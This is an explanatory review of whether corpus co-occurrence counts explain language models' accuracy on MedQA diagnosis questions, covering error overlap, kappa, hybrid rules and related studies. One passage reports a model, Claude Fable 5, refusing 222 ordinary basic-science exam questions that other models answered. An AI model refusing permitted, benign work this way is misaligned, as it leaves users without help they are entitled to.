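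FBPR scored about 16 points higher than the 2020 counting methods, but this difference doesn't measure how much counting improved in five years, because the two studies used different questions, text and search terms. The 2020 methods answered every type of question, with four options each, while FBPR answered only diagnosis questions, with five. Jin and colleagues used all the words and short phrases in the question and counted in textbooks containing 12.7 million tokens. Jia and colleagues searched the Dolma index, which has 2.6 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many, for five phrases that GPT-4o had selected as worth counting. Because the studies differ in all these ways, the higher score can't be attributed to any one of them.

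Jin and colleagues also tested a counting method on questions from mainland China's medical exam, where it scored 36.9% and the best neural model scored 70.1%. About three-quarters of those questions ask for a single fact, and the search engine usually found a passage containing the answer. The neural model could read that passage, while the counting method could only count its words. So even in 2020, counting could come close to a neural model on one exam and fall 33 points behind on another, depending largely on how well the neural model did.

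### Where models stand now

Scores on MedQA's test questions have risen a lot since then. The figures below cover all question types in the four-option version. Those from 2022 onwards come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who ran the newer models themselves in September 2026 and took the Codex, GPT-4 and human figures from earlier work.

| Model or group | Year of result or release | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
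| Guessing | | 25% |
| Textbook co-occurrence | 2020 | 31.1% |
| BioBERT-Large | 2020 | 36.7% |
| Codex | 2022 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2026 | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2026 | 94.7% |
| Human passing score | | 60% |
| Human experts | | 87% |

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. GPT-5 got 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 95.0%. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 questions, mostly basic-science questions from Step 1. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, or 79.7% if refusals count as errors. The other three models each got most of the refused questions right, so those questions were not especially hard. The leading models' margins of error overlap at this level, so MedQA can barely rank them.

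The two models that FBPR matched are far below this standard. OLMo scored 44.1%, while Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%. They answered different questions, and OLMo's had one more option each, but those differences cannot plausibly explain a 48-point gap. Size cannot explain it either, because the two models are almost equally large. OLMo was weak even for its time. The version tested dates from July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 67.5%. On MedMCQA, OLMo answered 54.9% of the diagnosis questions correctly, while the best current models get 83.8% on a sample of all question types. That is still below the 90% that Nananukul and Kejriwal give for human experts.

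Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their models was state of the art. Their result shows that counts alone can match a weak model's accuracy on diagnosis questions, but it doesn't show how a model gets 95% of MedQA right. Such a model may use the same associations more skilfully, for instance by recognising synonyms that FBPR treats as unrelated phrases, or it may work quite differently.

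Repeating the comparison with a newer open model such as Olmo 3, whose pretraining text is public, would be a direct way to learn more. A larger corpus alone probably wouldn't be enough for FBPR to match the newer model. Dolma has nearly twice as many tokens as RedPajama, and FBPR scored only 2.2 points higher with it, though the two corpora also differ in content. If the newer model scored far above FBPR on the same 719 questions, researchers could examine the questions that only the model answered correctly to see what the counts had missed.

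### Diagnosis without a list of answers

A MedQA question gives all the findings and the possible answers at once, whereas doctors usually have to ask for the findings and think of the diagnoses themselves. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests until it reaches a diagnosis.

The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

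MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third argues against whichever diagnosis the others favour. The last two watch the costs and check the work. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's past stomach-bypass surgery and a diet low in fruit, and proposed scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

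FBPR could not do this task, because it needs both a description of the patient and a list of diagnoses to rank. It might well have selected scurvy if given the right phrases and a list that included scurvy, because people often write about bleeding gums and scurvy together. But it has no way to determine that the patient's diet is worth asking about, or that nerve disease leaves the gums unexplained.

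The 83% is not comparable with a MedQA score. The physicians' 36% also calls for caution, because they were generalists and hospitals usually refer cases this hard to specialists. The journal publishes its cases, so the underlying model may have seen some of them in training. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation does not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

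## Do the counts predict which questions a language model gets right?

The counts only weakly predict which questions the two models tested by Jia and colleagues get right. OLMo and LLaMA both do better on the questions FBPR gets right than on the ones it gets wrong, but they also get many questions right that FBPR misses and miss many that it gets right. The near-ties in overall accuracy could not have revealed this, because overall accuracy doesn't depend on which questions are answered correctly, only on how many.

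### Same score, different questions

Two medical students with the same score may have got the same questions right or different ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 45 of 100 questions correctly. If they learned from the same notes, they may have got the same 45 right. If Ana studied only the heart and Ben only the nervous system, they may have got none of the same questions right. If Ana's result on a question is unrelated to Ben's, they will both be right on about 20 questions, because Ben will get about 45% of Ana's 45 right.

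Likewise, two language models with 50% accuracy can fail on completely different questions, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare two systems error by error. They used data on people and neural networks naming objects in altered pictures. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, even more than people did, but in two of three experiments the overlap between the networks' errors and people's was close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues hold that two systems with the same method must make similar errors, but that similar errors do not prove a shared method. For example, two sorting programs can work in quite different ways and always produce the same list.

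A large overlap between FBPR and OLMo would not prove that OLMo relies on co-occurrence. A small overlap would be evidence against this, but weaker evidence if either method is noisy, because a noisy method overlaps poorly even with itself. FBPR's choice, for example, can change when a different program extracts the phrases.

### How often both are right

This is how FBPR on Dolma and OLMo did on the 719 MedQA diagnosis questions:

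| | OLMo right | OLMo wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBPR right | 24.8% | 21.9% | 46.7% |
| FBPR wrong | 19.3% | 34.0% | 53.3% |
| Total | 44.1% | 55.9% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues report how often both methods were right and how often only one was. Subtracting these shares from 100% leaves the 34.0% of questions that both methods got wrong. The conditional accuracies and correlations below are calculated here from their published figures.

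OLMo answers about 53% of the questions correctly when FBPR is right (24.8 / 46.7) and about 36% when FBPR is wrong (19.3 / 53.3). The 95% interval for this 17-point gap is about 10 to 24 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

If the two methods' results were independent, both would be right on 20.6% of the questions (44.1% × 46.7%). The actual figure is 4.2 points higher, or about 30 questions. With the greatest possible overlap, FBPR would be right on every question that OLMo got right, and the figure would be 44.1%. The actual figure is less than a fifth of the way from 20.6% to 44.1%.

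A correlation puts the same comparison on a standard scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two methods are always right or wrong together. For right-or-wrong results, it is the excess joint success divided by the square root of the product of the four accuracy and error rates:

(0.248 − 0.441 × 0.467) / √(0.441 × 0.559 × 0.467 × 0.533) ≈ 0.17

A correlation of 0.17 is of little practical use for predicting whether OLMo will get a given question right. If you always predicted that OLMo would be wrong, you would be correct 55.9% of the time. If you instead predicted that its result would match FBPR's, you would be correct 58.8% of the time (24.8% plus 34.0%).

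The results for LLaMA 65B and FBPR on RedPajama are similar. Both were right on 24.2% of the questions, FBPR alone on 20.3%, LLaMA alone on 22.8% and neither on 32.7%. LLaMA was right on about 54% of the questions that FBPR got right and 41% of those FBPR got wrong. The correlation between LLaMA being right and FBPR being right is about 0.13. Leaving out the 32 questions on which LLaMA gave no usable answer hardly changes the gap between the two percentages.

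Even these weak correlations may overstate how much the models depend on co-occurrence, because an easy question tends to be easy for any method. Counts can track accuracy much more closely on other tasks. In their earlier study, Jia and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 between how often a medical abbreviation occurs with its meaning in the training text and how well models expand it.

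### When both are wrong

The wrong answers that two methods share can be more informative than the right ones. Any method that contains some medical information will tend to pick the right diagnosis, but that information alone does not explain why two methods would pick the same wrong one.

FBPR and OLMo chose the same option on 38.3% of the questions, and 64.7% of those shared answers were right. The other 35.3% were wrong, and they make up about 13.5% of all questions. Both methods failed on 34.0% of the questions, and in about 40% of those cases they gave the same wrong answer. If each had picked at random among the four wrong options, they would have matched 25% of the time.

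The pull also appears on the questions that FBPR gets wrong. On these, OLMo chose FBPR's wrong answer about 25% of the time, roughly twice as often as it chose each of the other three wrong options (about 13% on average). When LLaMA and FBPR both failed, they gave the same wrong answer in about 31% of cases, or about 34% excluding LLaMA's blank answers, which cannot match FBPR's.

The trouble with the 25% baseline is that wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that, on some question, people who get it wrong choose the four distractors (the wrong options) 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. Two such people, answering independently, will match with probability

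0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

This is slightly more than the 40% for FBPR and OLMo, even though the only thing the two people have in common is that both find one distractor plausible.

Real exam questions are often this uneven. Kilgour and Tayyaba (2015), in *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, examined 480 five-option questions from a British medical school. They found that 55% of the distractors each attracted fewer than 5% of students, and 18% attracted none. On average, a question had only 1.82 distractors that attracted at least 5% of students. MedQA's questions come from other exams, and language models may not choose the same wrong answers as students, but the true chance level for FBPR and OLMo is very probably above 25%.

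A better baseline would be specific to each question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built one for a set of 38 language models. To compare two models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. They found that wrong answers from different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would if the models spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. The 40% for FBPR and OLMo is 1.6 times the rate expected from evenly spread errors, well within that range.

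To do the same for FBPR, researchers would need many models' answers to the 719 questions, and the result would still be hard to interpret. Language models may all tend to choose the same distractor because it often appears near the patient's findings in the text they all trained on. There is some evidence of this on factual questions, where *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. A baseline built from other language models would subtract that shared tendency, and with it some of the effect the comparison is meant to detect.

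For comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyses how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one set of results, from 71 models answering four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. In another set, from 349 models answering mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13%.

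Dividing each excess over random choice by the largest possible excess adjusts for the different numbers of options. The result is about 40% and 34% for pairs of language models, 20% for FBPR and OLMo, and 12% for FBPR and LLaMA, excluding LLaMA's blank answers. By this measure, OLMo shares wrong answers with FBPR about half as much as language models share them with one another. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and because Kim and colleagues found that weaker models share fewer errors, and both OLMo and LLaMA are weak. But if OLMo mostly picked the option that FBPR ranks first, the two should have shared far more mistakes.

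### Agreement beyond chance

Jia and colleagues summarise the agreement with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They report agreement of 0.23 between FBPR and OLMo (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27) and 0.19 between FBPR and LLaMA (0.15 to 0.23), and describe it as weak. These values are consistent with a measure of how often two systems choose the same option, corrected for chance. If the five options are chosen about equally often, chance agreement is roughly 20%, and an observed agreement of 38.3% gives (0.383 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.23.

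This version of kappa is a little generous. Two methods that both know some medicine will match more than 20% of the time simply because both are often right, and Goel and colleagues criticise the measure for failing to adjust for accuracy. They propose a different chance level, which assumes that the two methods are right independently, each at its own rate, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For FBPR and OLMo, this is

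0.441 × 0.467 + (0.559 × 0.533) / 4 ≈ 0.28

With 28% as the chance level, kappa falls from 0.23 to about 0.14 for OLMo and from 0.19 to about 0.09 for LLaMA. Even these values may be too high, because the formula assumes that all distractors are equally tempting. Geirhos and colleagues compute kappa only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Their measure gives 0.17 for OLMo and 0.13 for LLaMA, the same as the correlations.

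When FBPR and OLMo agree, their answer is right 64.7% of the time, well above the accuracy of either alone. Jia and colleagues rightly call agreement a helpful cue to reliability, but two unrelated methods would provide the same cue, because they seldom choose the same option unless it is correct. Under the assumptions behind the 28% figure, two independent methods with these accuracies would be right on about 73% of the answers they agreed on. FBPR and OLMo fall short of that because they share so many wrong answers. FBPR and LLaMA share fewer, and they are right on 70.2% of the answers they agree on.

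Current models overlap with one another in which questions they get right much more than FBPR overlaps with OLMo. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* (Basdemirci and Tassoker, 2026) tested three models on 233 questions from Turkey's exam for specialist training. GPT-5.1 scored 97.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 96.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.1%, with no significant differences. Kappas for the models' agreement on which questions they got right or wrong were 0.45 to 0.61, which Basdemirci and Tassoker take as a sign that the models fail on different questions.

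That reading understates the overlap. All three models missed the same four questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one in a hundred exams of this length would include even one question that all three missed. The kappas are imprecise because the models missed only 14 different questions between them. A comparison of FBPR with a model this strong would be imprecise for the same reason. A model that scored 95% on the 719 diagnosis questions would miss about 36, and FBPR would miss about 19 of those even if their errors were unrelated.

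### Questions where the counts are most lopsided

If a model relies on co-occurrence, its answers should follow the counts most closely where the counts strongly favour one option. Jia and colleagues therefore analysed separately the questions on which FBPR gave its first choice a probability above 99% (197 with Dolma and 228 with RedPajama).

| Method | FBPR's first choice above 99% | All other questions |
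|---|---|---|
| FBPR on Dolma | 59.4% | 42.0% |
| OLMo Instruct 7B | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| FBPR on RedPajama | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 49.6% | 45.8% |

OLMo did slightly worse on the questions where FBPR was most certain, and LLaMA did slightly better. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance (p ≈ 0.25 and p ≈ 0.34). FBPR's accuracy on Dolma was 17 points higher on these questions. If OLMo had always chosen FBPR's top-ranked option on them, it would have scored 59.4% instead of 40.6%. So OLMo does not simply choose the option that the counts support most, even when that support is strong.

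This is weaker evidence than it may seem. FBPR's certainty measures how far one option is ahead, whether or not that option is correct, and FBPR is wrong on four in ten of these questions with Dolma and half of them with RedPajama. The accuracy figures do not show how often OLMo picked FBPR's top-ranked option on these questions. A model could pick that option on some questions where it is wrong, pick a different one on some where it is right, and end up with an unremarkable score.

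A certainty above 99% also doesn't necessarily mean a strong medical association, because overlapping phrases and zero counts can inflate it. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) corrects for this kind of overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities. Rescaling would make FBPR's certainties more realistic, but the same questions would still rank highest if the order of the certainties didn't change.

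A more direct test would measure how far the correct diagnosis scores above or below the highest-scoring distractor on each question, then check whether the model's accuracy rises with that margin. This would separate questions where the counts strongly favour the right answer from those where they strongly favour a wrong one. The 99% cutoff groups both kinds together.

### Letting the counts overrule the model

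If FBPR and a language model fail on different questions, combining them might do better than either one alone. Jia and colleagues tried a simple hybrid rule that keeps the model's answer if FBPR ranks it in the top three and otherwise uses FBPR's first choice.

On the question about the woman with double vision, FBPR ranked myasthenia gravis first, polymyositis second and ALS fourth. If LLaMA had answered ALS, the rule would have replaced it with the correct answer, myasthenia gravis, but it would have left a wrong answer of polymyositis unchanged.

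With LLaMA and RedPajama, the hybrid scored 50.8%, which is 3.8 points above LLaMA alone (95% interval 1.0 to 6.5) and 6.3 points above FBPR alone (2.5 to 10.2). Both gains remain statistically significant after adjustment for four tests. With OLMo and Dolma, the hybrid scored 47.3%, which is 3.2 points above OLMo alone and 0.6 points above FBPR alone. Neither gain is significant after the adjustment, although the first comes close (p = 0.059).

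Nearly half of LLaMA's gain comes from questions where it gave no usable answer and the hybrid used FBPR's first choice instead. This alone raises LLaMA's score from 47.0% to 48.8%. Overruling LLaMA's answers when FBPR ranked them fourth or fifth adds the remaining 2.0 points, or about 14 questions. Jia and colleagues do not test whether those 2.0 points are significant on their own.

The best rule differs between the two pairs. LLaMA does best with a cutoff at FBPR's top three, while OLMo does better with the top two (49.4%). OLMo does better still (50.1%) with a rule that accepts FBPR's first choice when its certainty exceeds 99% and applies the top-three rule otherwise. This fits the finding that FBPR beats OLMo by 19 points on those high-certainty questions but only matches LLaMA on the high-certainty questions in that pair. The 50.1% is the best of several variants tried on the same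 719 questions, so it probably overstates the rule's accuracy on new ones. The top-three cutoff is a fairer test because it is the middle rank of five and needs no tuning.

Far larger gains are possible in principle. At least one of the two methods was right on 66.0% of the questions for OLMo and 67.3% for LLaMA, so a hybrid that always chose the right method when there was one would reach those scores. The actual hybrid scores far lower because FBPR's ranking does not reliably indicate when the model is wrong.

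Jia and colleagues suggest that the models use different mechanisms from FBPR on the same text. The gains show that the counts contain some information about the right diagnosis that the models did not use, or did not use well. They don't show that the models reason, because two methods that both rely on association can still correct each other's mistakes. Combining language models can also help, even when they probably work in much the same way. In the genetics study by Basdemirci and Tassoker, a majority vote among the three models got one more question right than the best model did alone.

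## Does accuracy follow corpus counts on other kinds of question, and is the link causal?

On trivia questions, language models do much better when the question and its answer often appear together in the training text. Models trained without the passages where the two appear together do worse on the same questions, so at least part of the link is causal. Accuracy also follows counts on medical abbreviations. The link is weaker on tasks that need more than one fact, which may help explain why the counts in *Counting Clues* predict so little about accuracy on individual diagnosis questions.

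### Trivia questions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied how accuracy on factual questions depends on the number of relevant documents in a model's training text, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For example, for a question about which city the poet Dante was born in, they count a document as relevant if it mentions both Dante and the answer, Florence.

Kandpal and colleagues found these documents by entity linking, in which a program matches each name to an entry in a database of people, places and things. "Florence" and "City of Florence" can count as the same place, whereas FBPR's phrase search would treat them as different phrases. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. When a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often with the answer. They dropped questions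 with no relevant documents, because a count of zero usually came from a linking error.

The largest model tested was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000. The model had to write out each answer, so a guess would almost never have been correct. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

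A famous poet appears in many documents, so the rise in accuracy might only reflect fame. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also counted the documents that mention the question's entity alone or the answer's entity alone. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Fame seems to help mainly because famous names appear more often with the right answer.

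To check the counts, they read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% mentioned both entities but did not help answer it. The count is therefore a rough measure of how often the training text states a fact, which probably makes the link with accuracy look weaker than it is.

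Another possible explanation is that questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people answering Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But these people could read the answer in the background text, so they didn't have to recall it. Models given the right Wikipedia passage showed much the same pattern. Questions about rare facts are therefore not harder to understand, though the facts could still be harder to remember for reasons other than their rarity.

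### Training without the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues then tested directly whether the link is causal. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. Next they grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group, deleted every relevant document for those questions from C4, and trained a second model on what was left.

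Both models did badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, so the deletion made little difference there. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many. Both models answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the drop.

However, the deletion removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those questions too. Training a third model after deleting a random 30% of C4 would have separated the effect of this decline from the effect of losing the relevant documents. The decline probably explains only a small part of the drop, because they estimate that even five times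 as much training data usually improves accuracy only slightly.

A limit that matters more for diagnosis is that the deletion removed documents that merely mentioned Dante and Florence, such as a travel guide, along with those that said he was born there. The experiment shows that models need documents in which both names appear, but not whether they learn from the names being close together or from sentences that state the fact. It also covers only short factual questions, and Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether other tasks behave the same way.

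### When the frequent companion is wrong

A model that relied on co-occurrence alone would answer incorrectly whenever another word appeared with the question's subject more often than the answer did. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, describe earlier work on such errors, including a 2023 paper by Kang and Choi. In their example, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada instead of Ottawa because "Toronto" so often appears with "Canada". These errors are most common on rare facts.

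*Popular but Wrong* measures how common these errors are for three kinds of fact: who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. Its counts come from Wikipedia because the models' training text was not available. These errors made up 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. For five open models, the share was much lower on films (5% to 10%) and songs (9% to 16%). On basketball players it was 33% to 47%, but players and birthplaces rarely appear together on Wikipedia, so a difference of one or two articles could decide the comparison.

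For four of the five open models, at least half of the wrong directors they named appeared in no Wikipedia article with the film. The open models more often gave a wrong answer that was well known in general. On films, 48% to 64% of their wrong answers were more popular than the right one. Frequent co-occurrence with the subject of the question therefore explains some errors, but only a minority of those on films and songs.

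*Popular but Wrong* also divided the co-occurrence count by the film's popularity, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to the film. Among facts with similar co-occurrence counts, models were more accurate on those with a higher ratio. The ratio approximates the share of a film's mentions that involve the answer. For example, if an obscure film and a famous one each appear in ten articles with their respective directors, models are more likely to know the director of the obscure film when most of what people write about it concerns the director and most writing about the famous film concerns its stars.

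FBPR leaves out how often each finding appears in the text, because that total is the same for all five options. The total could still help predict which questions a model gets wrong, since a finding that appears with hundreds of diseases may be only weakly linked to each.

### Knowing that two words go together

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned a co-occurrence has also learned the fact. They invented facts about countries, capitals and animals that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for the lion. They then trained existing models further on these facts, using two kinds of text.

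The first kind of text stated each fact in ten wordings, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. The second kind only implied the fact. A passage might say that Copperton is coloured green and two other cities are red and blue, and then that the capital of Andoria is green. Copperton appears with Andoria no more often than the other cities do, so a model can't learn the fact from co-occurrence and has to connect the sentences.

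These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B:

| Task | Plain statements | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison using two facts | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question (which animal is Andoria's capital famous for?) | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A larger LLaMA model and Google's Gemma 7B showed the same pattern. They scored 35% to 36% on two-step questions after training on plain statements, and 81% to 91% after training on implied facts. The models trained on plain statements also gave "Copperton" about the same probability in a sentence saying it is the capital of Andoria as in one saying it is not.

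The experiment may exaggerate the problem because it used only a few dozen invented facts and short extra training. Pretraining text states common facts in far more than ten wordings. Still, the experiment shows that a model can answer every simple question about a fact yet fail to use that fact in a second step. High counts and good trivia scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can combine facts about a disease.

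### Recall and reasoning tasks

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared how closely models follow their training text on different kinds of task. They used the Pythia models, which range from 13 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, the open corpus those models were trained on. They first checked that the test questions were not in the Pile, so "memorisation" here means a general association rather than recall of a specific question.

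Their method pairs a phrase x from the question with a phrase y of related meaning from the answer. It then estimates from the corpus how likely y is, given x:

P(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x)

C(x, y) is the number of times phrases x and y appear in the same document, and C(x) is the number of times x appears. Wang and colleagues compare the corpus probability based on these counts with the probability the model gives to y, given the question and the earlier part of the correct answer. The two rankings correlate if the model tends to give high probabilities to the pairs that have high probabilities in the corpus, and they call this correlation distributional memorisation.

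On TriviaQA the correlation was above 0.35. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the correlation with three-word phrases was above 0.25 for subjects that mostly need knowledge and lower for subjects that mostly need reasoning. With five-word phrases, it was about the same for both groups. There was no significant correlation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or on translation.

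Larger models followed the corpus more closely on TriviaQA but less closely on MMLU, although they did better on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that recall tasks depend more on memorisation and reasoning tasks more on generalisation. The maths result only weakly supports this. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so their probabilities are little evidence of how a capable model solves them.

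The translation result shows why accuracy that rises with corpus counts does not by itself prove memorisation. The models translated better from languages whose phrase pairs were more common in the Pile, but their output probabilities did not follow the frequencies of those pairs. More French text can make a model better at French, even at sentences unlike any it has seen. Similarly, a model may do better on well-documented diseases because it has learned more about how they work, not only because their names appear near the right symptoms.

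Wang and colleagues also looked for causal evidence without retraining. For each test example, they retrieved 50 documents from the Pile and estimated, at several points in training, whether learning from each document would make the right answer more likely. Documents containing both phrases helped more than documents containing only the answer phrase. The estimated influence was greatest on TriviaQA and smallest on translation. These results agree with Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, but they come from a tiny sample of the corpus and are estimates of an effect that retraining would measure directly.

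### How the link changes during training

Two studies from 2025 followed open models through pretraining. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models with a simple predictor that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus and counts what follows it there. On TriviaQA, this run was five tokens or shorter in about 89% of cases, so the predictor captures stock phrases rather than links across a whole document.

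The models' match with this predictor rose early in training, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came after the peak. The models apparently learned common phrases first, and what they learned later improved their answers more. Li and colleagues note that their evidence is mainly correlational.

Counts of whole facts, by contrast, correlated strongly with recall for most of training in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested an OLMo 7B model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in its training on Dolma, the corpus that *Counting Clues* also uses for OLMo. It measured a fact's frequency by the number of documents that mention both its subject and its object. After about 41 billion tokens of training, frequency was only weakly related to recall. The correlation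 between log frequency and the chance of recall was 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and still 0.93 at 1.7 trillion.

These figures are far higher than the correlation of 0.17 between OLMo's and FBPR's success on diagnosis questions, but the two are not comparable, because the chance of recall is averaged over many facts, which removes most of the variation between individual facts. Liu and colleagues also predicted individual results with the rule that the model will recall an English fact if at least 108 documents mention both parts. The rule was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate.

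Models recalled some facts in non-English languages even when the facts were rare in those languages, usually because the English version was common. This happened mainly with names. The effect is small, but it means a model can sometimes use what it learned in one wording to answer in another, which a count of exact phrases will miss.

### Medical abbreviations

The clearest medical evidence comes from the earlier study by Jia and colleagues, which tested whether models know what doctors' shorthand means. Part of the study used MedLingo, 100 questions they built around abbreviations from hospital discharge notes, with very little context to reveal the meaning. OLMo Instruct 7B got 54% right, LLaMA 65B got 71%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger commercial model from 2024, got 96%.

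A page can contain "cancer" but use "CA" for California, so counting documents that contain both an abbreviation and its meaning is not enough. Jia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether each document in a sample of up to 500 used the abbreviation in the medical sense, then multiplied the full document count by the share that did. If 10,000 documents contain both terms and 40% of the sample uses the abbreviation in the medical sense, the estimate is 4,000. For MedLingo, they made a second estimate from documents that use the abbreviation in the right sense without spelling it out, and kept the larger estimate.

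Accuracy on MedLingo rose with these estimates, but the reported correlations are for CASI, an older and larger set of clinical notes with 147 pairs of abbreviations and meanings. They were 0.56 to 0.72 with the filtered estimates and 0.44 to 0.66 with raw counts. For OLMo and Dolma, filtering raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.72.

The correlations do not show which text the models learned from. LLaMA 7B's accuracy correlated at 0.64 with counts from Dolma and at 0.56 with counts from RedPajama, which is much closer to its real training data. The RedPajama counts were rougher because the search index went offline during the study. But Kandpal and colleagues found that different corpora rank trivia facts in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a count from any large web corpus mostly reflects how common something is online.

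Individual abbreviations can depart a long way from the trend. These are some of the exceptions that Jia and colleagues followed across LLaMA models of increasing size:

| Abbreviation and meaning | Estimated documents | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC, post anesthesia care | 25 | 60% | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| AMA, advanced maternal age | 844 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 94% |
| PD, phosphate dehydrogenase | 1,889 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
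| OP, operative | 167,626 | 28% | 78% | 28% | 40% |

The last two may be explained by competing meanings, since "PD" often stands for Parkinson's disease and "OP" on web forums usually means the person who started the discussion. The first may be easier than its count would predict because the CASI notes sometimes reveal the meaning. The AMA row shows that a larger model can learn from fewer documents than a smaller one needs, so a link measured on a 7-billion-parameter model may be weaker in a much larger one.

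### Which patients get which disease

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, compared counts, model outputs and real disease rates. For 89 diseases, they counted how often the Pile mentions each disease within 250 tokens of words for a sex or an ethnic group. They also measured the probability models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease are usually from a given group. Official US disease rates were available for 15 of the diseases.

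The models' rankings of the groups had almost no correlation with the real rates. Rankings from models trained only on the Pile were usually closer to the corpus counts, especially for sex, but still agreed poorly with them. The agreement was no better for diseases that the Pile mentions more often.

The measurements may be part of the problem. The counts for "white" and "black" include phrases such as "white blood cells", and white people are the group mentioned most often in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models' answers also depended heavily on the language of the test sentences. Llama 2 70B ranked Black patients first for all 89 diseases in Spanish and white patients first for all 89 in Chinese. Such uniform rankings probably reflect how the model handles the sentence more than what it has learned about each disease.

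*Cross-Care* shows that web text can be a poor guide to who gets a disease, and that a model's output need not follow the text closely even on a simple association. It does not test diagnosis or FBPR's prior, which assumes that diseases people write about more are more common, because it compares groups of patients within each disease rather than one disease with another.

### Why diagnosis questions may differ

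The question about Dante depends on one link, between Dante and Florence, and the number of documents containing both is a fair measure of how many chances a model had to learn it. The MedQA question about the woman with double vision involves five findings and five diseases, which makes 25 links, so no single count measures how well the training text prepares a model to answer it.

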